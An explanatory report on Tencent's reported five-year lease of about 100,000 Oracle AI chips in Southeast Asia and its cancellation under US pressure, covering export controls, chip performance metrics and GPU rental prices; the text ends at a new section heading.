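# The Tencent–Oracle lease of 100,000 AI chips outside China, 2026: terms, motives and cancellation

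## The deal in outline, and the terms needed to follow it

In 2026 Tencent, a Chinese internet company, signed a five-year lease on about 100,000 advanced AI chips in data centers that Oracle, an American software and cloud company, runs in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported the lease on 1 October and put its value at about $7 billion. On 4 November the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled it under pressure from the Trump administration. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for chips used to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies from data centers abroad.

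Most of what the public knows about the lease comes from those two newspaper reports, which rely on unnamed people familiar with the matter. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) summarizes the first report, and *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the second. Neither company had confirmed the lease when the news broke, as Holloway (2026) noted in *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease*, and Reuters could not immediately verify the cancellation. The rule is better documented because its text is public. It was published and took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

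### The two companies

Tencent is based in Shenzhen, and its founder, Pony Ma, is still its chief executive, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). It is best known for WeChat, which much of China uses to send messages and pay bills, and it is one of the largest video game companies in the world. It also sells cloud computing, which means renting out processing power and storage over a network. The Next Web's *China's CXMT wins a reported $3bn memory deal with Tencent* (2026) ranks it among China's largest cloud operators. In the Oracle deal, Tencent was the customer renting computing power. Its own AI models are called Hunyuan, and it has been adding AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to WeChat.

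Oracle made its name with database software, which companies and governments use to keep their records. More recently it has become a builder of AI data centers. It signs up a large customer, buys the chips and rents them out for years. Its biggest such customer is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In a single quarter of 2025 Oracle announced contracts worth $317 billion, most of it from OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal account that The Decoder summarized in *OpenAI signs 300 billion cloud contract with Oracle according to WSJ*. Oracle has to pay for the chips long before the rent covers their cost. The Decoder expected it to borrow the money, and by November 2026 Stan was describing an expansion funded partly by borrowing.

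### What an AI chip does, and why it takes thousands of them

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. It is usually a graphics processor, or GPU, from the American company Nvidia. GPUs were first designed for video games, where drawing images requires many small calculations at once, as AI does.

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To produce an answer, a computer arranges the parameters in grids, or matrices, multiplies them by numbers representing the user's input, and repeats this through many layers. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly than an AI chip. Nvidia (2022) introduced the H100, a chip that is still a common yardstick, and described its tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to multiplying two matrices and adding a third. The main version of the H100 has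 528 tensor cores, which together can perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second on short, 8-bit numbers.

Training sets the model's parameters. The computer runs a passage of text through the model, measures how far the model's prediction was from the real continuation, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next passage. Running the model after training is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

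Two limits keep a single chip from doing this work for a large model. One is memory. Nvidia has used a model with 395 billion parameters to illustrate the H100's speed. At two bytes per parameter, that model fills 790 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so storing it takes ten chips. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips must also store the running corrections to each parameter.

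The other limit is time. For example, a training run of 10^25 operations would need about 160 years on one H100 at its full theoretical speed. It would need less than four days on 16,000 H100s, the number Nvidia assumed in a 2022 projection for training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Real clusters take considerably longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The connections between chips matter almost as much as the chips themselves, because thousands of processors that each hold a slice of one model have to exchange results constantly, and a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. Nvidia sells the H100 in servers of four or eight. Within a server, each chip can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbors, and Nvidia designed a switch system to extend that fast network to as many as 256 chips. Larger clusters join these groups over a slower network. Tencent's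 100,000 chips were to be spread across several data centers, so the largest single machine Tencent could have assembled from them would probably have had far fewer chips than that.

Inference is easier to spread out than training, because a handful of chips can answer one user's request without communicating with the rest. It takes thousands of chips only when there are many users. A company that wants to put AI agents into an app as widely used as WeChat needs chips for inference as well as for training.

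### Renting instead of owning

An offshore lease here means a contract by which a company rents computing power from chips that someone else owns in another country. The tenant gets remote access, meaning it uses the chips over a network without possessing them. Its engineers, who may be in Shenzhen, send a program and data to the data center, start the job and monitor it. When training ends, the tenant can download the resulting file of parameters and run the model elsewhere. The leased chips stay outside China throughout. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) describes regulators' concern that restricted users obtain the computing power without receiving the chips.

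In such a contract, the cloud company usually buys the chips, houses and cools them, replaces the ones that fail, and pays the electricity bill, which it recovers through the rent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia's data sheet, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. The cloud company also bears much of the risk that newer chips will reduce the value of the old ones. A long lease shifts some of that risk to the customer, who has promised to keep paying for the same machines for years.

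The tenant avoids all this but gives up control. It can compute only as long as the landlord keeps the account open, whereas a company with chips in its own building can keep computing regardless of what a foreign government later decides. The landlord has to obey both its own government and the government of the country where the data center stands. If access ends, the tenant keeps whatever it has already downloaded but loses the capacity it was counting on.

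### Export controls and the agency behind them

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission, called a license, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the main export controls on commercial goods with possible military uses are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these regulations, decides on license applications and pursues violators. BIS describes its mission as serving national security, foreign policy and economic objectives together. These objectives can conflict over AI chips, because blocking a sale also deprives an American company of revenue.

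The EAR still apply to an item after it has left the United States. Sending an AI chip from California to Malaysia is an export. Sending the same chip on from Malaysia to China is a reexport, and handing it to a different user inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Any of the three may need a license. Whether it does can depend on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

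A license requirement is also less strict than a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can review applications with a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or case by case, which leaves the outcome open. It can switch items between the two without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

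All of this concerns things that move from one place or holder to another. In a lease the chips stay where they are, and in October US rules still allowed Chinese companies to rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), addresses that situation. The rule uses the abbreviation "SI" throughout for "super intelligence", which an executive order has made the US government's official term for artificial intelligence. The agency's press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

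### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To control powerful chips and leave ordinary ones alone, the regulations need a number for power. They use total processing performance, or TPP. The legal definition appears in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula has a 2 in front because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. If a chip contains several processing units, their values are added together.

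The score includes bit length because chips can multiply shorter, less precise numbers faster, so speed alone would be misleading. On many AI chips, halving the length doubles the speed, and multiplying the two gives the same score at either length. If a chip's score still varies with length, the highest score counts.

For the H100 the calculation needs one correction. Nvidia's data sheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips part of the work because many entries in the matrices are zero, and which doubles the nominal speed. The regulations count only dense matrices, those without such shortcuts. Nvidia's technical description from 2022 prints the two speeds side by side, in rounded and preliminary form, as 2,000 and 4,000. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and so:

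TPP of the H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800

At 16 bits the dense speed is half as high and the numbers are twice as long, so the result is the same. At 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations often use, the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second and would score only 4,288, which is disregarded because only the highest score counts. Multiplying the printed 3,958 by 8 gives about 31,700, twice the legal value.

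One threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. TPP measures a chip's theoretical maximum speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how much work a cluster gets done.

Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips the lease covered, as Downing (2026) pointed out in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. If they were all H100s, their combined TPP would be about 1.6 billion. The total would be higher with the faster chips Nvidia has since released.

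## What the contract said and how it is known

Neither Tencent nor Oracle has published the contract. Its known terms come from the people who spoke to Zijing Wu of the Financial Times, whose account Dina summarized. They described the lease's length, size, location and value, and an upfront payment of about 30%. The newspaper called it Tencent's largest overseas lease.

### The reported terms

Five years is longer than the initial term of Tencent's best-known earlier lease. Datasection, a Japanese neocloud (a company that mainly rents out AI chips), contracted most of its first batch of chips to Tencent for three years with optional extensions, according to a late-2025 report carried by the brokerage Webull. The accounts of the Oracle deal mention no extensions and give no start date. The term of such contracts often starts when the provider delivers working chips, so five years of use could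 end well over five years after the signing.

A lease of 100,000 chips was a large increase for Tencent. At Datasection, it had access to a significant portion of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the technology site Wccftech. The number was less remarkable for Oracle. Notebookcheck's *Oracle signs $40 billion deal for 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips* describes a purchase four times as large for a single OpenAI site in Texas. These comparisons are rough because no report explains what was counted as a chip in the 100,000 figure, and a GB200, which Nvidia sells as one "superchip", joins two GPUs to an ordinary processor.

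"Advanced" is also imprecise. In November Reuters described the chips as unavailable in China because of curbs by both Washington and Beijing, in a report that Business Standard ran as *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Several models fit that description, because a chip can be missing from the Chinese market either when Washington withholds it or when Beijing does not want companies to buy it. According to the report on Webull, President Trump ruled out foreign access to Nvidia's top Blackwell chip in November 2025 and a month later decided to let Nvidia sell the older H200 to China.

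The location, several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia, does not establish how many host countries' laws would have applied. Oracle does not necessarily own the buildings it uses. On the Indonesian island of Batam, for instance, it planned to lease facilities from an operator called DayOne, according to The Exchange Asia's *Oracle Advances Indonesia Cloud Strategy with DayOne Partnership*.

Reuters described the $7 billion as an estimate, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) wrote in *騰訊據報從甲骨文租用10萬枚AI晶片* that the agreement was expected to be worth about that much. Neither said who made the estimate or how. Any error in it carries over into the implied hourly price, which Downing's headline put 43% below standard H100 rates. Spread evenly over the term, the sum comes to $1.4 billion a year. w.media's *OpenAI to rent 4.5 GW of data center power from Oracle* (2025) put OpenAI's 2025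 agreement with Oracle at about $30 billion a year, roughly twenty times as much.

Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, calculated that 30 percent of $7 billion is $2.1 billion. That equals 18 months' rent at the average rate. Patrizio wrote that Tencent would pay the rest over the five-year term. Equal installments would be about $82 million a month, but no report gives a payment schedule.

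Reports differ slightly on how the deal ranked. Dina called it Tencent's largest overseas lease deal with a US cloud provider, so a deal with a provider from another country could have been larger. Reuters reported in *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026) that Tencent signed "its largest overseas lease deal" with Oracle, a US cloud provider. The broader reading, that it was Tencent's largest overseas lease deal with a provider from any country, is probably right, because Reuters repeated it in November in a less ambiguous word order. The Datasection contracts, the nearest known comparison, were about a sixth of the size.

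### How reserved capacity usually works

Cloud companies rent out AI chips mainly on demand or by reservation. On-demand customers take whatever chips are available, pay by the hour and leave when they like. Customers who need thousands of connected chips for years cannot rely on that, so they reserve chips under a negotiated contract. The Oracle lease looks like a reservation because it has a fixed term and a large prepayment. The description below is of general practice, and the reports confirm only parts of it for this deal.

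The cloud provider normally sets aside particular machines for the customer and wires them into a cluster that nobody else uses. For a very large customer, it may equip a whole site, as Oracle did for OpenAI in Texas. Oracle has announced a design for up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs in one cluster, so its technology did not require spreading Tencent's chips over several sites. The availability of buildings and electricity is a more likely reason, though no report gives one.

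The provider then installs the chips in batches. The customer tests each batch, and rent on it begins once the customer accepts it. Datasection's "first batch" for Tencent suggests such a sequence. A single delivery date would be unusual for 100,000 chips at several sites, and the contract could have been in force for months before Tencent used most of them.

Once a batch is accepted, the customer usually owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips, an arrangement lawyers call take-or-pay. The landlord insists on this because it has bought expensive equipment for one customer and may not easily find another at the same price. The customer therefore tries to keep the chips in use, and sometimes rents out those it does not need. Tencent executives have described similar plans for the company's new computing power in general. It would first be used to train larger Hunyuan models, then to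 run them, and later perhaps be rented out through Tencent Cloud. Whether the Oracle contract allowed subletting is unknown.

A prepayment helps the supplier buy the chips and protects it if the customer defaults. The contract usually credits the money against later bills, so the customer is in effect lending to the supplier, interest-free unless the supplier lowers the rent in return. The customer also takes on the risk of having to recover any unused prepayment if the service stops early.

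That makes the termination clauses important. A typical contract lets the customer leave if the landlord misses delivery dates by too much, and lets the landlord leave if the customer stops paying. Leaving merely for a better offer tends to be expensive or impossible. American suppliers also commonly reserve the right to suspend service that would break export rules. Such a clause would not clearly have covered the Oracle cancellation, which the Financial Times reported 15 days before the new rule took effect. A broader clause, triggered by government objections or an expected change in the law, might have covered it. Nobody has reported the contract's wording, which would determine what each side owed the other.

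### Where the story comes from

The October report relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest, whose summary ran on the news site RYT9 on 1 October. Most other coverage repeats what they told the newspaper. Reuters relayed the news within hours, on 30 September US time, but said it could not immediately verify the report. Dina noted that The Next Web had not verified the story either, and according to Patrizio, the companies had still not confirmed it by 9 October. Reuters was still unable to verify it in November, when Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions. Dina also cited the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, which reported that Tencent's chief financial officer, John Lo, had attributed the company's negative second-quarter cash flow to AI infrastructure spending and prepayments for computing power. His explanation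 concerns Tencent's accounts as a whole and does not confirm a contract with Oracle.

Some reports look more independent than they are. ChinaTechNews stated as fact that Tencent had "executed" the agreement, and named no source. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) credited "two people familiar with the plan" without mentioning the Financial Times. It is most likely a retelling of the newspaper's report from the day before, because the facts match, including a visit to Tencent by officials from Guangdong province.

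Company accounts provide little evidence about the contract. US companies report their backlog, the value of signed but undelivered contracts, as a total and need not list every customer. A $7 billion contract equals about 2% of what Oracle signed in one quarter of 2025, so it would not stand out in the total.

Tencent reported its third-quarter results on 18 November, two weeks after the news of the cancellation. The business review in its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), covers new AI models and Tencent's own GPU rental business but does not mention Oracle. On the earnings call, chief strategy officer James Mitchell said that payments had been abnormally high in the second and third quarters. He expected prepayments to fall, and perhaps reverse in some quarters, now that Tencent had secured long-term contracts, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain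 at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the US embargo would slow AI down but that Chinese suppliers would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Neither remark identifies Oracle, and both are consistent with either one very large prepaid lease abroad or several smaller ones.

There is still fairly good evidence that the deal existed. The Financial Times reported on it twice, five weeks apart, and the large prepayments it described match what Tencent told investors. The exact figures are less certain because they all come from the same few people.

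The retellings disagree on two points: whether Tencent had signed anything, and whether 100,000 was an approximate number or a maximum.

| Report | Date (2026) | Status of the deal | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 30 September | signed | about 100,000 |
| RYT9 | 1 October | signed | about 100,000 |
| 信報財經新聞 | 1 October | agreed | about 100,000 |
| Dina | 2 October | signed "this year" | about 100,000 |
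| Business Standard, Reuters text | 4 November | a contract, canceled | about 100,000 |
| Business Standard, its own summary line | 4 November | proposed | about 100,000 |
| Stan | 4 November | an agreement, cancelled | about 100,000 |
| EconoTimes | 5 November | proposed | as many as 100,000 |

Tencent had very probably signed the lease. According to RYT9, the Financial Times reported that the cost of the lease had weighed on Tencent's second-quarter free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers), and companies do not normally pay for a lease they have not signed. The word "proposed" appeared only after the deal had collapsed, and in the Business Standard it appears above a Reuters text that calls the deal a contract.

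"About 100,000" is a better reading than "as many as 100,000", which only EconoTimes used, and late. "As many as" would suggest a ceiling, with Tencent free to take fewer chips. EconoTimes also wrote that the arrangement "excluded use in China", which might have kept Tencent's engineers in Shenzhen from logging in. Reuters reported only that the chips themselves were unavailable in China. EconoTimes seems to have presented a fact about the market as a term of the contract.

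### What was never disclosed

The published accounts leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge the lease:

- The chip model. Oracle rents out both Nvidia and AMD chips, and Patrizio warned against assuming that these were Nvidia's.
- The countries and sites. Oracle announced a large cloud investment in Malaysia, which Fortune (2024) compared in size to Amazon's $6.2 billion pledge there, and it had the Batam plan in Indonesia. No report ties either to Tencent.
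- The signing date. Dina's "this year" is the only direct statement. If the lease did affect second-quarter cash flow, Tencent had paid at least part of the upfront sum by the end of June and must have signed by then. That quarter's negative cash flow, $2.06 billion, is very close to the reported prepayment of $2.1 billion, but cash flow is the net result of everything a company earns and spends, so the match may be a coincidence.
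- The delivery schedule, and whether any chips were in use when Oracle cancelled. Stan and EconoTimes both wrote of access that Tencent "would have" had, which suggests that it had little or none. Reporters also write that way about a contract cut short, so the phrase is weak evidence.
- The parties on paper. Tencent reached Datasection's chips through a third party. The Oracle reports mention no intermediary, but they do not say which Tencent company signed, or in which country.
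- The rules for ending the contract, including any refund of the prepayment and any penalty for Oracle.

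## The price per chip and the chip market in 2026

At $7 billion for 100,000 chips over five years, the price is $70,000 a chip, or $14,000 a year. That is about $1.60 per chip-hour, the usual unit for rental prices. If this is 43% below standard H100 rates, as Downing wrote in Tom's Hardware, the standard rate is about $2.80.

A benchmark of $2.80 an hour is reasonable for short rentals of H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes an index that blends cloud companies' prices with a survey of contract prices. The index was between $2.80 and $2.83 in each of the first three months of 2026, according to the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

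The discount varies widely with other benchmarks. EconoTimes also reported a median advertised price of $3.53, which would put Tencent's price 55% below the market. Oracle's list price works out at $10.75 per H100-hour, based on monthly figures that Thunder Compute, a competitor, published in August. Tencent's price is 85% below that, but customers who rent thousands of chips negotiate and do not pay list prices. One-year contracts are a fairer comparison. According to SemiAnalysis, they cost $1.50 to $2.05 per H100-hour in January 2026, a range that includes Tencent's $1.60.

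### What the $1.60 leaves out

The figure is right only if Tencent can use every chip for the full five years, a total of 4.38 billion chip-hours. If the five years instead ran from the signing, Tencent owed the full $7 billion regardless, and Oracle delivered the chips at an even pace over the first two years, Tencent would lose the equivalent of one year's use of the whole order, or 20% of the chip-hours. It would then pay about $2.00 for each remaining chip-hour. If the rent on each batch began only on delivery, as is common, the price would stay near $1.60. Every $1 billion of error in the estimated $7 billion changes the hourly price by about 23 cents.

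The prepayment also raises the real cost, because money Tencent pays at the start can no longer earn interest. Accountants compare payments made on different dates by discounting them, which means converting each one to its value on a single day. At 7% interest, a dollar due in a year is worth about 93 cents today. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the data center company IREN pays about 7% on debt it raised for a contract with Microsoft. The table applies that rate to the Tencent lease, with the credit for the prepayment spread evenly over the term and each year's rent counted as due in the middle of the year.

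| | Paid at the start | Paid each year | Value at the start, at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prepayment | nothing | $1.40 billion | $5.94 billion |
| 30% upfront | $2.10 billion | $0.98 billion | $6.26 billion |

Both versions add up to $7 billion, but at 7% interest the prepayment makes the lease about 5% more expensive, the same as raising a rent paid monthly from $1.60 to $1.68 an hour. At 10% interest, the equivalent rent would be $1.72. If Oracle instead credited the prepayment against the first 18 months' rent, Tencent would get its money back sooner, and the equivalent rent at 7% would be $1.63.

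If both the two-year delivery and the prepayment are counted, Tencent would pay about $2.10 an hour, a quarter below the $2.80 benchmark. The prepayment matters less in a comparison with other contracts, because the contract prices SemiAnalysis quotes are for customers who typically pay 25% upfront.

### If the chips were newer than the H100

Nvidia followed the H100 with the H200, which has more memory, and then with the B200 and B300 of the Blackwell generation. All of them rent for more than the H100, so $1.60 would be a much deeper discount on any of them.

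Two sets of prices from shortly before the Financial Times report show how much deeper. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, by the Korean journalist 정 (2026), gives the 7 September values of the rental indices published by Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing. *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, lists the new on-demand prices that Nebius, a neocloud, announced from 1 October.

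| Chip | Ornn, 7 September | $1.60 is lower by | Nebius, from 1 October | $1.60 is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 51% | $4.50 | 64% |
| H200 | $4.56 | 65% | $5.40 | 70% |
| B200 | $6.75 | 76% | $8.50 | 81% |
| B300 | – | – | $9.50 | 83% |

Tencent's earlier lease from Datasection is a useful comparison because it involved the same customer and known chips, which Wccftech identified as B200s and B300s. Tencent agreed to pay more than $1.2 billion for at most 15,000 chips, or at least $80,000 a chip. Over a three-year initial term, that is at least $3.04 an hour per chip, nearly twice the Oracle price. If the $1.2 billion also covered extensions to five years, the minimum would drop to $1.83 an hour.

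Purchase prices also suggest that Blackwell chips at $1.60 an hour would have been a poor deal for Oracle. IntuitionLabs, which collected price guides in the late summer of 2026, gave $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight H100s and $400,000 to $500,000 for one with eight B200s. That is $31,000 to $40,000 per H100 and $50,000 to $62,500 per B200. Tencent's $70,000 per chip over five years would have left Oracle $30,000 or more per H100, but only $7,500 to $20,000 per B200, for the network, building, electricity, staff and interest. Oracle buys in bulk and probably pays less than these prices, and it could keep renting out the chips after five years, but they would be old by then.

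The price also makes it unlikely that "100,000 chips" meant 100,000 of the two-GPU GB200 superchips, because Tencent would then have been paying 80 cents per GPU-hour for some of the best hardware on the market.

### Why a five-year contract costs less per hour

Long contracts are much cheaper per hour than short ones. Cape Fear Advisors compared what customers pay per megawatt of data center capacity, which allows comparison across different chips. The neocloud CoreWeave charged about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months in the third quarter of 2026. IREN's recent three-year contracts brought in more than $20 million, and contracts of five years or more brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Customers on the longest contracts therefore paid between about a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. The comparison is rough, because the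 contracts also differ in date, chips and customers, and the companies do not all measure megawatts the same way.

The discount partly reflects lower risk. A company that rents by the hour must charge enough to cover the hours when its chips sit idle, while a tenant on a five-year lease pays for those hours itself. A long contract also makes borrowing cheaper. IREN pays a little over 7% on debt for its five-year Microsoft contract and 9% on debt for customers with weaker credit, according to Cape Fear Advisors, though the customers' credit explains part of that gap. SemiAnalysis pointed out in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that a single large sale also saves a neocloud the cost of making dozens of small ones.

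The other reason is that both sides expect chips to lose value as they age, so a five-year price averages in the lower rents of later years. From the second half of 2023 to October 2025, one-year H100 rents fell by nearly a quarter a year, judging by the midpoints of SemiAnalysis's published ranges. If a landlord could rent out an H100 for $2.35 an hour, the one-year price in March 2026, and expected that to fall by 20% each year, its hourly rents over five years would be $2.35, $1.88, $1.50, $1.20 and $0.96, an average of $1.58. At March prices, then, $1.60 over five years would not have been a discount for H100s. In January, when the midpoint was about $1.78, a landlord who expected rents to fall by only 5% a year would also have arrived at $1.60.

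Long contracts are not always cheaper, however. CoreWeave renewed some customers' contracts for older A100 chips for three years at rates typical of one-year contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Contracts of similar length can also differ widely in price. Anthropic and Google both rent chips from SpaceX under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period, but Cape Fear calculates that one pays about $5.27 an hour and the other $11.46.

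### How prices moved from January to October

The signing date matters because chip rental prices started rising around the time Tencent was probably negotiating. One-year H100 contracts fell to a low of about $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026 they cost $2.35, almost 40% more, and SemiAnalysis found that cloud companies had no on-demand capacity left for any chip. In April prices ranged from $2.10 to $2.70. If five-year prices had risen in proportion from January to April, the same lease would have gone from $1.60 to about $2.16 an hour, an increase of almost $500 million a year for 100,000 chips. Five-year prices probably rose less than that, because they depend more on what people expect for 2029 or 2030.

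RYT9 relayed that the lease affected Tencent's second-quarter cash flow, which suggests that Tencent had signed by the end of June. Tencent's capital expenditure also suggests this. ChinaTechNews reported that it rose 176% from a year earlier to 53 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) that quarter, mainly because of advance payments for computing and data centers. A prepayment of $2.1 billion would be 28% of that total. Neither source establishes when the companies agreed on the price, which could have been months before Tencent paid.

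Rental prices for Blackwell chips rose faster than those for H100s. Ornn's B200 index more than doubled in about six weeks, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. By 7 September it was at $6.75, nearly three times the March figure. During the spring, the B200's premium over the older H200 grew from 28 cents an hour to $1.80.

The H100's price was less steady and varied by index. In late May two indices were nearly equal, at $2.64 from the data company Silicon Data and $2.63 from Ornn. Silicon Data's index had risen gently to that level, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then crashed, according to the guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. Ornn's index rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, but the neocloud index that EconoTimes cited was only about $2.62 in mid-September, as calculated from its October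 value. A discount based on a single day's index can easily be ten percentage points off.

Suppliers' own price increases confirm the rise. CoreWeave told investors that its prices had risen by about 25% across its chips in July, as Cape Fear Advisors noted. Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% for the H100 and 21% for the B300 on 1 October, the day the Financial Times reported the lease.

Purchase prices are harder to track because Nvidia sells mostly through server makers and large buyers negotiate in private. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, almost four years after the chip came out. IntuitionLabs found prices of $30,000 to $55,000 for the H200 and $30,000 to $50,000 for the B200. Its sources put a rack of 72 GB300 chips, the top of the Blackwell range, at $3 million to $6.5 million. These are asking prices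 and third-party estimates from a single season, so they do not show how much purchase prices rose during the year. SemiAnalysis, however, reported that server makers raised their prices sharply early in 2026.

### Why rents rose

The increase began with demand for running models. In late 2025 companies started to use freely downloadable models on a large scale, and early in 2026 AI agents, coding tools and image and video generators added far more demand. An agent runs a model many times to finish one task, so it needs much more computing than a chatbot answering one question. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, according to SemiAnalysis, which treated the company's coding agent as the most visible sign of the change. Tunguz noticed that jumps in the B200's price tended to coincide with releases of major models.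 Labs release models so often that some overlap is likely by chance, but new models do bring new users.

A memory shortage then kept some chips that Nvidia could have supplied off the market. An AI server needs ordinary memory chips as well as the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of server memory were heading for four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. At those prices, some cloud companies no longer expected a good return on new clusters and delayed or dropped them.

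Chip production was tight too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, was short of capacity on its most advanced production lines, and SemiAnalysis listed high-bandwidth memory among the other bottlenecks. Before an AI chip can go into a server, a factory has to mount the processor and its stacks of memory side by side on a common base with thousands of tiny connections. Few factories can do this step, called advanced packaging. New packaging lines take many months to equip, so a rise in rents cannot bring many more chips to market within the same year.

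Chips also need a building with enough electricity. SemiAnalysis reported rising prices for data center space and for gas turbines, which some data centers use to generate their own power. A company with ready sites could charge more because it could run its chips while others waited.

Companies' responses to the shortage then made it worse. AI labs renewed their leases on H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market, and cloud companies ordered hardware early to avoid the next price increase. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Companies that could not get Blackwell chips took H100s, so the older chip's price rose when it would normally have fallen. The shortage had eased by late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described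 a sudden surplus, but that came too late to affect Tencent's price.

### Which explanation fits the low price

The lease's long term and early date explain most of the gap if the chips were H100s. Tencent's $1.60 was within the range for one-year contracts in January, and five-year contracts normally cost less than one-year contracts. The size of the order may have lowered the price further. Sun (2025), describing leaked Oracle documents, wrote that Oracle and its competitors had offered big discounts on chip rentals to win very large AI customers. Nobody has published the price of a smaller or later Oracle lease on the same chips, so it is not possible to tell how much of the discount came from the order's size, length or date.

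Oracle's need for cash can explain only a small part of the gap between $1.60 and $2.80 an hour. At borrowing rates of 7% to 10%, getting $2.1 billion early would save it interest worth 8 to 12 cents an hour. The prepayment alone would account for the whole gap only if Oracle valued cash as if it were borrowing at more than 90% a year. A company might also accept a low price to close a deal quickly, but in the spring of 2026 companies leasing out chips had more customers than they could supply.

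It is harder to judge whether the chips were old. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips, so 100,000 of them would need about 208 megawatts, and Tencent's $1.4 billion a year would be $6.7 million per megawatt. That is below the cheapest five-year contract in Cape Fear's comparison, at $9.7 million, and below the cost of building and equipping a site, which Cape Fear put at $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year over five years. If the chips were H100s, they would draw 70 megawatts on their own. Even if the rest of the equipment doubled that, Oracle would earn $10 million per megawatt, which is above the cheapest contract and within the cost range. The comparison is weaker if SemiAnalysis' 50 megawatts include cooling, since Cape Fear's figures for five-year contracts mostly do not.

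On price alone, the chips are more likely to be H100s or H200s than anything from the Blackwell generation, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, Oracle lost nearly $100 million renting out Blackwell chips in one quarter of 2025, according to the documents Sun described, so a price below cost does not rule out Blackwell. Second, 100,000 spare H100s would have been very hard to find. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis had trouble locating even 64 H100s or H200s for rent, and half of the providers it asked had sold out. Oracle would probably have had to buy chips for Tencent, and a company placing a new order in 2026 had little reason to choose a design from 2022 unless the customer wanted it for the price. New H200s would be a compromise between H100s and Blackwell chips, at $40,000 to $52,500 each by IntuitionLabs' server prices.

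## Why Tencent needed computing power abroad

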